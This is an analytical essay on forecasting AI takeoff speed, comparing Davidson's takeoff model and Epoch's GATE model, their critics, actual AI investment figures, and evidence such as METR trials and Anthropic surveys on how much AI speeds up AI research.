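Davidson first estimates the length of takeoff by dividing the effective compute gap by the rate at which effective compute grows, without counting any help from AI. In this simple calculation, world spending on AI chips and FLOP per dollar each double about every three years, and software efficiency doubles every 2.2 years. Together, these make effective compute grow a little over twofold a year, or about a third of an order of magnitude (OOM). Hardware progress gradually speeds up, which brings the average to about 0.4 OOMs a year. For the first few years, companies can also devote a growing share of the world's chips to the largest training run, which raises the rate to about 0.7. Davidson's average over the whole gap is about 0.5 OOMs a year, so a gap of four OOMs takes eight years. A gap of two would take only two or three years, because the growing share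 of chips covers half of it.

Help from AI shortens this. As in the task model, people move to the remaining tasks, so automating a share x of research speeds it up by at least 1/(1−x). In Davidson's best guess, the speedup is at most the cube of that, because the elasticity of substitution is two thirds. The table uses only the minimum speedup, under the assumptions that tasks are spread evenly over the gap and that AI speeds up all growth in effective compute equally.

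| Effective compute (FLOP) | Tasks AI can do | Time without AI's help | Average speed-up | Time with AI's help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^32 to 10^33 | 20–40% | 2 years | 1.4 | 1.4 years |
| 10^33 to 10^34 | 40–60% | 2 years | 2 | 1 year |
| 10^34 to 10^35 | 60–80% | 2 years | 3.3 | 0.6 years |
| 10^35 to 10^36 | 80–100% | 2 years | 10 | 0.2 years |
| Whole gap | 20–100% | 8 years | 2.5 | 3.2 years |

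Half of the gap now takes three quarters of the time, and the last 20% of tasks take about ten weeks. The overall speed-up of 2.5 agrees with Davidson's full simulations, but the total of 3.2 years is close to his central result only by coincidence. In the table, AI speeds up spending as much as research, and ideas don't get harder to find. Both simplifications make takeoff too short, while using the minimum speed-up makes it too long.

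The Full Takeoff Model has additional bottlenecks that lengthen takeoff from eight years to about twelve. Automation then shortens it to about five, the result with Davidson's best guess for every input. The Monte Carlo simulation brings it down to three. Epoch drew 10,000 sets of inputs and redrew those that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research. That ruled out many combinations of AGI being easy to reach and the gap being wide, so the median gap fell from 4 to 3.3 OOMs and takeoff fell to about four years. Some draws also made research much easier to automate than other work, which removed about another year.

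| Percentile | Takeoff in the whole economy | Takeoff in hardware and software research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.8 years | 1.6 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 14.6 years |

These durations cover only the runs in which AGI arrives before 2100. The median date for full automation was 2043. Epoch's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives slightly different medians, 3.6 years and 2045. Takeoff looks slower in research because it is measured from an earlier date, when AI can do 20% of research tasks but a smaller share of other tasks.

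One year before full automation in the median run, software efficiency doubles every 0.2 years and world output every 0.7 years. Davidson thinks this output growth is too fast, because the model assumes AI is deployed everywhere without delay. He also adjusted the takeoff durations by judgement. He added about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff under one year, to allow for sudden jumps in AI ability, and lengthened the other takeoffs by about 30% to allow for practical delays. His median stayed at three years, with a 20% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 20% chance of more than ten.

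### Can one number describe what AI can do?

The model ranks all AIs on a single scale, although their skills are very uneven. A chess program, for example, can beat every human at chess but do nothing else. Davidson acknowledges this problem, particularly for the evidence from brains, which treats intelligence as one quantity and so makes the gap between partial and full automation look small. AI has an advantage at tasks where training data is plentiful, answers are easy to check or mistakes do little harm, so it might automate 20% of tasks long before it can do the rest. He notes that machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive work people did in 1700, most of it in farming, using methods that were far from enough to automate the rest.

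Davidson's remedy is to allow a wider gap. This works as long as more effective compute eventually unlocks every task, even if some tasks need far more than others. It doesn't cover tasks that need data nobody has collected or a new kind of algorithm. Davidson also gave about a 6% chance to a jump near human level worth more than ten years of earlier progress, in which case even a wide gap might be crossed very quickly.

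### Being able to automate and doing it

The 20% and 100% marks refer to what AI could do after at most a year of adaptation, so the three-year figure doesn't predict how quickly companies will replace workers. Davidson expects AI to take about ten years to go from actually doing 20% of tasks to doing more than 95%, if developers manage to align AGI with human intentions. New technologies normally spread slowly, workers and firms would resist being replaced, and people would hesitate to let AI make important decisions.

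But the feedback loop depends on companies using AI. An AI that could design better chips won't make them cheaper until a chip company uses it. Davidson argues that AI developers and chipmakers would adopt AI sooner than most, since they face less regulation and don't have to win over wary customers. His argument is most convincing for software research, where the developer of the AI is also its user. A slow rollout elsewhere would mainly reduce growth in world output, which contributes less to effective compute than research does.

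In a comment on Davidson's post, Benjamin Hilton asked about the model's assumption that workers who lose their jobs to AI move to other tasks immediately. Davidson agreed that this is unrealistic and that delays would slow takeoff, but he thought the problem was smaller in AI research, where he expected AI to take over parts of a researcher's job rather than the whole job. Hilton also doubted that there is enough evidence for semi-endogenous growth models to support a forecast. Davidson knew of no better way to estimate what extra research spending would achieve, since extending past trends would miss the effect of a large rise in spending. He used a wide range of values for the returns to research in the simulations.

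### Kannegieter's arguments for longer timelines

Trent Kannegieter's *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* accepts the feedback loop but gives five reasons to expect later dates. Not all five affect the three-year result, because an obstacle that arises before AI can do 20% of tasks delays takeoff without making it longer.

His first concern is that effective compute, the product of software, FLOP per dollar and spending, leaves out the quality of the training data. AI-generated text could contaminate the internet, and lawsuits, unions and publishers could restrict access to human work. Davidson agreed with the direction of the argument but thought synthetic data might be better than random text from the internet. His report had already listed the omission as a limitation. He later moved to the research organisation Forethought and in September 2026 published an article titled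 *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion (but they will slow it down)*.

Kannegieter also argued that more compute would not teach the existing kind of AI to reason abstractly, and that AI could not do jobs where mistakes are dangerous until someone found a better method. One of his examples was ARC, a set of visual puzzles on which the best program in November 2023 scored 31% and people averaged 84%. Davidson thought abstraction might come with scale, though he allowed that new algorithms, such as ones for memory, might be necessary and could cause delays. Later AI models have scored far above 31%, but their scores don't show how much of the gain came from scale and how much from new methods, or whether AI is reliable enough for jobs where mistakes are dangerous.

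The third argument is that automation would raise GDP less than the model assumes. Kannegieter imagines a trader who costs a bank $100,000 a year and brings in $150,000. The bank should replace him with a program that costs nothing and brings in $140,000, so automation can reduce output at the task itself. Total output still rises if the trader finds other work worth more than $10,000 a year, but Kannegieter cites evidence that displaced workers often end up in worse jobs or none. Davidson strongly agreed that his GDP assumptions were unrealistic, but he doubted that this changes much, because effective compute depends more on the share of GDP that goes into AI than on GDP itself. It would matter more if weak economic results delayed the surge in investment.

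Kannegieter's fourth argument concerns λ, the exponent in Jones's equation that represents the penalty for doing research in parallel. The model sets it at 0.7, so doubling the research effort makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. Kannegieter preferred a value close to 0.1, which makes progress only 1.07 times as fast. He relied on Tamay Besiroglu's *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), which estimates it at between 0.02 and 0.13 for parts of machine learning. In the model, this delays full automation from 2040 to 2045. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo got a delay of only two or three years with settings that had AGI arriving sooner.

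Davidson conceded that his penalty might still be too small but gave reasons to doubt one this large. When a field grows quickly, salaries rise and the average researcher gets worse, so money appears to buy less progress. Neither would happen with copies of an AI. A severe penalty would also make it more valuable to run fewer AIs at higher speed, an option that human researchers don't have. Kokotajlo added that the penalty should not apply if AI did the coding and the same researchers worked twice as fast, because no extra work would be happening in parallel. These replies suggest that 0.1 is too pessimistic for AI researchers, but they don't establish 0.7.

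The last argument is that China might invade Taiwan, where TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Kannegieter estimated that losing TSMC would set hardware back by about 20 months, and he quoted a 2023 forecast of a 40% chance of a full-scale invasion by 2035. Multiplying the two gives an average delay of eight months, although the actual delay would be either zero or much longer. Davidson's reply did not address Taiwan, and the model cannot represent a sudden loss of chip factories. The loss would lengthen takeoff only if it came after AI could do 20% of tasks, or if the chip shortage lasted until then.

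## How do the models decide how much is spent on AI?

A chip shortage would limit how much computing power companies could buy, but a takeoff model also needs to specify how much they want to buy. Davidson sets the growth of spending by hand and speeds it up once AI has proved valuable. Epoch AI's GATE model instead calculates how much spending would be worthwhile, given everything AI will later be able to do. The two approaches produce enormously different amounts.

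### Davidson's wake-up

Davidson believed that AI well short of AGI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the world economy, yet the market for AI chips in 2022 was only about $20 billion. In the *Takeoff speeds report* he argues that governments, technology companies and militaries will eventually "wake up" and raise spending as fast as they can, until it reaches trillions a year. He expected them to wake up after some impressive demonstrations, and at the latest when AI was already adding tens of trillions a year. The simulation needs a definite trigger for this increase, so he chose the point where AI can automate about 6% of tasks.

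| Spending on | Yearly growth before the wake-up | Yearly growth after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips suitable for AI, worldwide | about 20% | 22% |
| The largest training run | about 75% until 2030, then as fast as chips | 97% at first, later 22% |
| Hardware research | 4–5% | 17% |
| Software research | about 20% | 25% |

These are continuous rates, so 22% means a rise of 25% over a full year, and 97% means spending multiplies by 2.6. The "before" figures for chips and training runs follow from Davidson's rough guesses that, by 2030, spending on suitable chips would grow fivefold and spending on the largest training run would grow 400-fold.

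The wake-up barely changes the growth in chips. Davidson assumed that factory capacity would by then limit growth, however much buyers were willing to pay. He based the 22% growth rate on TSMC's sales growth, the growth of munitions production in the Second World War and the time it takes to build a chip factory, and called this evidence only weakly relevant. He would have been surprised by a rate below 10% or above 40%. "Spending" here means the number of chips, since he left out the price increases a rush to buy would cause.

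Spending on the largest training run can grow faster than the supply of chips only until the run reaches its maximum share of them. Davidson put that maximum at about 10% of the computing the world could do in a year, for instance 30% of all chips for four months. If training runs were still far below that maximum and the effective compute gap were small, one company could cross the whole gap by buying most of TSMC's or Nvidia's output for a year. Companies that scale up early make such a sudden takeoff less likely because they leave less room for a jump later.

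In Davidson's model, chip spending can grow faster than the economy until it reaches 10% of world output, or about $10 trillion a year. Davidson reasoned that if AI did the work of human brains, its chips might earn about as much as wages, which he put at 60% of output. He then cut the figure heavily, because running AI has other costs and AI might earn less than people do. The cap on hardware research spending is 3%. In most runs, AGI arrives before chip spending reaches its cap.

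Faster growth in hardware research spending takes more than ten years to have its full effect, because progress in the model depends on all research spending to date. Davidson worried that he had been too cautious, since a real wake-up might bring a one-off jump in spending as well as faster growth.

His model does not account for whether the profit from a training run would justify its cost, which he considered a significant weakness. If AI companies capture little of the value they create, they might struggle to raise much more than $5 billion for a training run, even after the wake-up.

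### A planner who sees the future

*GATE* (2025), the technical paper on Epoch's model, assumes that the world economy is run by one decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on hardware and software. The planner chooses the split that gives a representative household the most valuable stream of consumption over all future years. In the default version, the planner knows in advance how much compute it will take to automate every task.

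The model has three parts. The first converts spending on chips and research into effective compute. The second converts effective compute into a share of automated tasks, much as Davidson does, and into a number of "digital workers" to perform them. In the third, digital workers, people, capital and natural resources produce output, and the planner spends some of it on the next round of chips and research. Growth is semi-endogenous because hardware and software efficiency follow Jones's equation for ideas, with money in place of researchers. Both improve more slowly as they near physical limits, and technology outside AI stays constant.

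Effective compute changes according to:

dC/dt = s·C − 0.3·C + I·H·S

C is the world's effective compute, s is the growth rate of software efficiency, and I is the value of new chips at ordinary prices. H is the computing power a dollar buys, and S is the level of software efficiency. Better software improves every chip already installed, while better hardware improves only new ones. The 0.3 comes from an estimate that 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

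Buying chips faster than the industry can comfortably make them costs extra. GATE has a formula for these adjustment costs:

cost = V·((1 + a·g)^χ − 1)/(χ·a)

V is what the existing stock would cost at ordinary prices, and g is the year's purchases as a fraction of that stock. The constants a and χ set how steeply costs rise, and Epoch considers values of χ above 2. If a is 1 and χ is 3, expanding the stock by 10% in a year costs about 10% more per new chip than the ordinary price. Each new chip costs 2.3 times the ordinary price if the stock doubles in a year, and seven times the ordinary price if it quadruples.

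With costs like these, a planner who knows that the chips will be needed starts buying early. In the same example, quadrupling the stock in one year costs 21 times V, while doubling it in each of two years costs 7 times V (leaving aside wear and falling prices). The reward is also very large, since AI would take over much of the work behind the world's $50 trillion in yearly wages. Bringing full automation forward by even a year can therefore justify trillions in spending. The planner also has reasons to wait, because chips lose value quickly, later ones are better, and a household that expects to be rich soon has less reason to save now. With GATE's default settings, the gain from automating sooner far outweighs these reasons.

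### What GATE's default settings produce

According to Epoch AI's announcement of its *GATE* model (2025), the planner immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) gives slightly higher figures of 24% and $25 trillion for 2025. The planner takes much of this money from ordinary investment, years before AI produces much. Investment in computing alone may pass 10% of world output, about fifty times its level when Epoch released the model. While automation is under way, the world economy grows at 2 to 20 times its usual rate of 3% a year.

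GATE's default run gives growth of 23% for 2027. Potlogea and Ho found that growth could exceed 20% with only 30% of tasks automated, while growth above 30% needed about 50 to 70%. This surprised them because GATE's elasticity of substitution between tasks is only about 0.6. But under the task model's ceiling formula, automating 30% of tasks at that elasticity raises the ceiling on output about 2.4-fold, which leaves room for five years of growth at 20% if capital keeps up.

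In its guide to the model, Epoch AI describes these numbers as conditional on the assumptions and calls the quantitative results unreliable. The software that searches for the planner's best choices can also make mistakes, so Epoch advises users to change the settings slightly and see whether a strange result persists. Epoch's announcement calls the immediate spending of 20% of output on AI unrealistic and attributes it to the assumption that AI can replace all human labour without extra equipment such as robots. Potlogea and Ho consider 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

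Three optional changes to the model are meant to make its predictions less extreme. One makes developers ignore part of the benefit their research brings to others. Another makes investors think there is a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks. The third stops displaced workers from moving to other tasks. The first change alone hardly affects initial investment, but adding the second cuts it from 24% of world output to about 15%. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation.

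### What the reviewers thought

Epoch AI published two reviews along with the GATE model. In one, the economist Ben Golub praises the model's distinction between hardware and software improvements, which he considers new in economics and critical for modelling investment. His main criticism is that GATE holds constant how well people and AI work together, although an AI that assists experts today may supervise or replace them later.

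Golub thought a planner was a reasonable place to start because, with complete and competitive markets, private investors would make the same choices, except about research whose benefits spill over to others. He wanted the model to include taxes, subsidies and other things that push private investment away from the planner's choice. He also doubted that companies necessarily invest too little in AI research, since they don't bear all the risks it creates.

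In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, says GATE handles the reinvestment of AI income in chip factories better than earlier models. But he says it makes "fatal assumptions" that amount to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people. Even the 95th-percentile scenario on the website was much slower than the takeoff he considered most likely. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that software efficiency in GATE could rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the world economy grew by more than 1,000% in that year.

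The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed the model in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), an episode of their podcast on Empiricrafting. They put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and reading the paper did not change their estimate much. Benzell worked out that even if AGI arrived the next day, it would have to take over every job that can be done remotely, perhaps a quarter of all work, to come close to that growth. He entered the most pessimistic training requirement that the model's website allowed and still got growth of 10% a year by 2030, so the model seemed to him to rule out a future without takeoff.

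Benzell mostly criticized GATE's planner. Real laboratories duplicate one another's training runs, so he would have divided the training figures by the number of leading laboratories, about five. Automation would also move income from workers to owners of capital, who may save a different share of it, and governments can raise or lower total saving by running deficits. He wanted users to be able to choose the saving rate. Fradkin objected less to the planner, because many respected growth models have a representative household. He guessed that companies invest too little overall because they can't capture all the gains. Both valued GATE because it gives technologists and economists the same explicit assumptions to argue over.

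Potlogea and Ho reply that they had already allowed for several of the sceptics' objections, and that continuing to add bottlenecks risks forcing the model towards a result someone wanted. They add that critics attack GATE from both directions, and conclude that confidence either for or against explosive growth is unjustified. But opposite criticisms don't show that a model's errors cancel out. Greenblatt is mainly concerned with how fast AI could improve and Benzell with how the economy would respond, so both could be right.

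The GATE paper's view of investment is harder to accept. It treats the gap between $25 trillion and actual spending as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, while acknowledging that it can't fully explain the gap. The optional changes to the model still leave a very large gap. Spending is one of the few GATE outputs that we can already check, so an error this large is at least as much reason to doubt the model as to doubt investors.

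### What companies have actually spent

The best record of AI investment comes from a few large American companies. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| Year | Capital spending | Rise on the year before | Relative to US GDP | Relative to US private fixed investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
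| 2022 | $155 billion | – | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 51% | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 69% | 1.2% | 7.1% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 98% | 2.4% | 13.7% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 44% | 3.4% | 19.2% |

The totals are worldwide and include some warehouses and offices, so the comparisons with the US economy are approximate. The 2026 figure comes mostly from the companies' own forecasts. None had given formal guidance for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's figure from contracts, leases and other commitments.

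Two companies have since raised their spending plans for 2026. Amazon's rose from $200 billion to about $220 billion, according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (July 2026). Alphabet's rose from $180 billion to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (July 2026). These increases bring the five-company total close to $800 billion.

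GATE's figure of $25 trillion for 2025 is about 65 times what the five companies spent that year. The figure also covers research and spending by the rest of the world, but even if total AI investment was five times what those companies spent, it was too high by a factor of about 13. The model did get the order of events right, since its planner, like real companies, spends heavily before AI has automated much of the economy.

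By Davidson's rule, the companies seem to have woken up. Their spending has grown far faster than the 25% a year he expected for chips after the wake-up, partly because these totals also include land, buildings and any rise in prices. The forecast for 2026 is still less than 1% of world output. Spending would take more than a decade to reach his cap of 10% if it grew by 25% a year, and less than four years if it kept doubling every year.

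No one has measured whether AI can automate 6% of tasks, so we can't tell from these figures whether he set the trigger at the right level. A full wake-up in the model also includes faster growth in hardware and software research, which capital spending doesn't measure. The figures do support a wake-up in data centre construction, where he expected factories to be the main limit.

### Spending on expectations

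Wachter and Wachter argue that the five companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with the investment. Oracle is the clearest case, with estimated capital spending of $105 billion for 2027, more than the $90 billion of revenue it expects in its 2027 financial year. It announced a $50 billion financing programme to pay for the construction. Part of Amazon's estimate depends on whether the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic can keep paying what they have committed.

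Wachter and Wachter infer companies' expectations from their spending. If companies invest only when they expect at least to break even, the planned investment implies that AI has made the sector about 2.7 times as productive. This alone would add about 5 percentage points in total to US GDP growth by 2030. If there is also a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years, the addition could be as much as 58 points. These figures are derived from the companies' beliefs and are not independent evidence that the beliefs are correct, because a company that overestimates AI will invest too much.

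Rising GDP is weak evidence too, because building data centres adds to output whether or not the AI they run automates anything. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found that AI-related investment boosted US demand very strongly in the first three quarters of 2025 but contributed less to GDP growth.

In Davidson's rule, spending on AI rises after AI starts automating tasks. If people spend sooner because they expect this automation, effective compute grows sooner and takeoff starts earlier. But training runs will then already be using more of the available chips, which leaves less room for a sudden increase in training compute and tends to make takeoff longer.

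Expectations can also collapse, and neither model represents this well. Spending under Davidson's rule grows until it reaches the cap, and GATE's default planner is never wrong about the future. GATE's option for uncertain investors does better because they revise their beliefs as they see what AI can do, but it still doesn't include companies that could run out of money while waiting for returns.

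Spending could fall even if the companies turn out to be right. Suppose they want 2.7 times as much computing equipment as before, and 30% of it wears out each year. Expanding that much in one year takes 6.7 times the usual investment, close to the estimated sevenfold rise from 2022 to 2027. After that, replacing worn-out equipment takes only 2.7 times the original investment, 60% below the peak. Without another jump in productivity, spending would fall sharply after a boom like this one, which Davidson's rule doesn't allow for.

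## How much does partly automated research speed up AI progress?

AI can do part of the research at an AI company long before it can do all of it. Forecasters express the resulting speedup as the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI's help than it would with human researchers alone and the same compute. With a multiplier of 3, software improves as much in four months as it otherwise would in a year. AI 2027 assumes a multiplier for each stage of its scenario.

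Nobody can observe the multiplier directly, since no leading laboratory works without AI to provide the comparison. Most published figures measure something else.

### Code, speed and total progress

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites company figures in which the share of code written by AI at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. This share is easy to count, but it doesn't measure how much of the work AI does. AI may write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, and people still have to decide what to build and check the result.

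An engineer's own speed-up is closer to the multiplier, but it depends on which tasks you count. If AI takes an hour to build a data dashboard that would take a person a week, the task is about 40 times faster. But research gains little if the engineer would otherwise have done without the dashboard. METR (2026) therefore asked technical workers separately about "speed", meaning how much longer the same tasks would take without AI, and "value", meaning how much more useful work they get done with it. METR considers value the better guide to research progress, though people find it harder to estimate.

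Total AI progress also depends on training compute, which grows whether or not AI helps with research. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and they cite training compute growth of four to five times a year. On those figures, software accounts for about 42% of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. A multiplier of 2 would then make total progress 1.4 times as fast. With the highest estimate they list, a tenfold improvement in algorithms each year, the same multiplier would make total progress 1.6 times as fast.

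### Amdahl's law

How much time AI saves depends on how much of the work it leaves to people. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument about processors in 1967, and the same formula works for research:

speed-up = 1/((1 − x) + x/s)

Here x is the share of research time spent on tasks AI can help with, and s is how many times faster those tasks become. If AI reduces the time they take to zero, x/s is zero and the formula becomes the minimum speed-up from Davidson's model, 1/(1 − x), which is 2 when x is 50% and 10 when x is 90%. If the tasks become ten times faster, the speed-up is 1.8 when x is 50% and 5.3 when x is 90%.

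The law explains why AI can write most of a company's code without greatly speeding up its research. Suppose researchers used to spend 30% of their time writing code, and AI now does 80% of that work without taking any of their time. This frees 24% of their time and makes them about 1.3 times as fast. If they spend 10% of their original time checking the AI's code, the speed-up falls below 1.2. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic.

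The calculation assumes that researchers spend the time they save on the remaining work, and that all of this work is necessary. They may gain more if they can rearrange a project to rely more on what AI does well.

### The limit from experiments

Researchers also need chips to find out whether their ideas work. The simplest way to include experiment compute is the CES formula, here with equal weights and an exponent of −0.5:

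R = (½·L^(−0.5) + ½·E^(−0.5))^(−2)

Research output can be modelled as R = (½L^(−½) + ½E^(−½))^(−2), where L is research labour, E is experiment compute, and all three variables start at 1. The exponents correspond to an elasticity of substitution of two thirds. If AI supplies unlimited labour and compute stays the same, the labour term disappears and R rises to (½)^(−2), or 4. Automating 90% of research time makes labour ten times as productive by Amdahl's law, but raises output only 2.3-fold.

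The limit of 4 depends heavily on the weights, which are only an example. The limit is 9 if compute has a weight of one third and 2.25 if it has a weight of two thirds. In Jones's equation, duplicated effort would reduce the effect on software progress further.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) favours a formula with no ceiling, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, for increases of up to about thirtyfold. The exponents are a judgement, and the post describes a labour exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 as somewhat plausible. The table shows the multiplier under each formula when experiment compute stays the same.

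| Research labour multiplied by | Multiplier, CES with exponent −0.5 | Multiplier, labour^0.55 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Unlimited | 4 | no limit |

The formulas nearly agree for small speed-ups, so it would be hard to tell from today's AI which one is right. They differ by more than a factor of two once labour has grown thirtyfold, and takeoff forecasts depend on that range.

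### Can researchers make up for scarce chips?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from how much of each AI companies pay for. This elasticity is the percentage by which a company's compute per researcher rises when compute gets 1% cheaper relative to wages.

Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, in 27 observations that each describe one company in one year. They took headcounts from a business database and chip prices from cloud rental rates. They took average wages for some years from financial statements and filled the gaps from sources such as job postings and salary websites.

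In the first version of their model, research needs raw computing power, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58, which would make labour a good substitute for compute. In the second version, researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, so each experiment needs more compute as training runs grow. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

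The results are opposite because the price of a unit of computing fell steeply relative to wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right. The first version has better data, but including the size of training runs moved the estimate from one extreme to the other, which shouldn't have happened if their size didn't matter.

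Their least reliable figure is each company's research compute. They took a ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could therefore be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024: about 90% of its R&D compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

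Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, partly because of the data and partly because it is unclear whether larger training runs require larger experiments. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed for the second reason. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at the largest scale, but they can already extrapolate some results from very small models and may get better at it. Tadepalli leaves experiment compute out of the model.

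A company could settle much of this by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Timing developers with and without AI

METR ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%.

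The trial is now a better guide to how people misjudge their own speed than to what AI can do. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published results from more than 800 tasks the following February (METR 2026). AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the original developers and 4% for the new ones. Both intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the original developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

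METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done that way. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

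Even a reliable result would not be enough to calculate the multiplier, because the trials timed software tasks outside AI companies, and much of AI research consists of choosing and interpreting experiments. If an 18% time saving applied to all research work, labour would be about 1.2 times as productive, and the multiplier would be about 1.1 under either formula.

### What AI users report

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, students and managers about their own gains from AI. The median answers to three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, while the median answer about speed was 3 times. For one of the value questions, the median was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027.

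These answers may well be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and the most enthusiastic AI users may have been the most likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the overestimates in the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had given at least two answers of 10 times or more. It could review public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. If the medians are right and apply to researchers at AI companies, the multiplier would be between about 1.2 and 1.5.

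Anthropic reported a much higher figure in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Technical staff estimated how many times more productive they were with the model than with no AI, and the geometric mean of their answers was about 4. METR describes the survey as a 130-person Slack poll. Anthropic estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast, noting that promising ideas need testing at scale, which takes compute.

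It also says that doubling overall progress would take about ten times as much uplift, or roughly 40 times. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, that implies an exponent of about 0.19, so an uplift of 4 makes progress 1.3 times as fast. Redwood Research thinks doubling would take far less. Its formula turns a labour speed-up of 4 into a software multiplier of about 2.15. Assuming that algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress, total progress becomes about 1.75 times as fast, and a labour speed-up of 5.3 is enough to double the rate of progress. Redwood Research understands that the required speed-up is about 8 under the successor to the AI 2027 model. Under the CES formula in the table, with the same two-thirds share, it is about 14.

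Part of this disagreement may come from different meanings of "uplift". A fourfold uplift could mean that a company's staff work four times as fast, that it has the equivalent of four times as many staff, or that its current tasks would take four times as long without AI. The first is a larger gain than the second, because extra people duplicate work and need coordination. The third differs from both, since staff may have chosen their current tasks because AI does them well. Anthropic did not say which meaning its staff had in mind.

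Redwood Research guesses that AI made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast, which its formula converts to a multiplier of about 1.3. It has little confidence in that guess. If the true speed-up were 4, its median forecast for an AI that could replace a leading project's whole coding staff would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away, mostly because it would conclude that AI is already more capable than it had thought. Cunningham and colleagues also consider 4 very likely to be an overestimate, and calculate that even a speed-up of 4 would not be enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself.

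### Counting the work that AI does

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, which requires evidence from inside companies. Most such evidence so far comes from the companies' own counts. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More lines don't necessarily mean more progress, for the same reasons that the AI share of code is weak evidence of it.

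Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is closer to a suitable input for the models, because it covers research and development as a whole. It tracks the share of work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, as rated by Anthropic's own models. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. If that work would otherwise have taken 26% of staff time, and if supervision takes no time, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1.35. The multiplier would then be about 1.2 with experiment compute unchanged. The speed-up would be smaller if AI mostly does low-value work, and larger if AI also helps substantially with the other 74%.

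Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to AI that writes code for its own researchers had grown 100-fold in six months. A company is unlikely to take that much compute from other research unless it expects a benefit, so the increase is some evidence that AI has become more useful. It doesn't show how much more useful, and the share could still be small if it started out tiny.

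### Has progress itself become faster?

Anthropic also looked for the effect in the results of its research. For the Mythos Preview system card, it combined scores on hundreds of benchmarks into one capability index and compared the index's recent rate of improvement with its earlier rate. The recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as high, depending on the point Anthropic used to separate the two periods. The estimate is uncertain because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure the newest model well.

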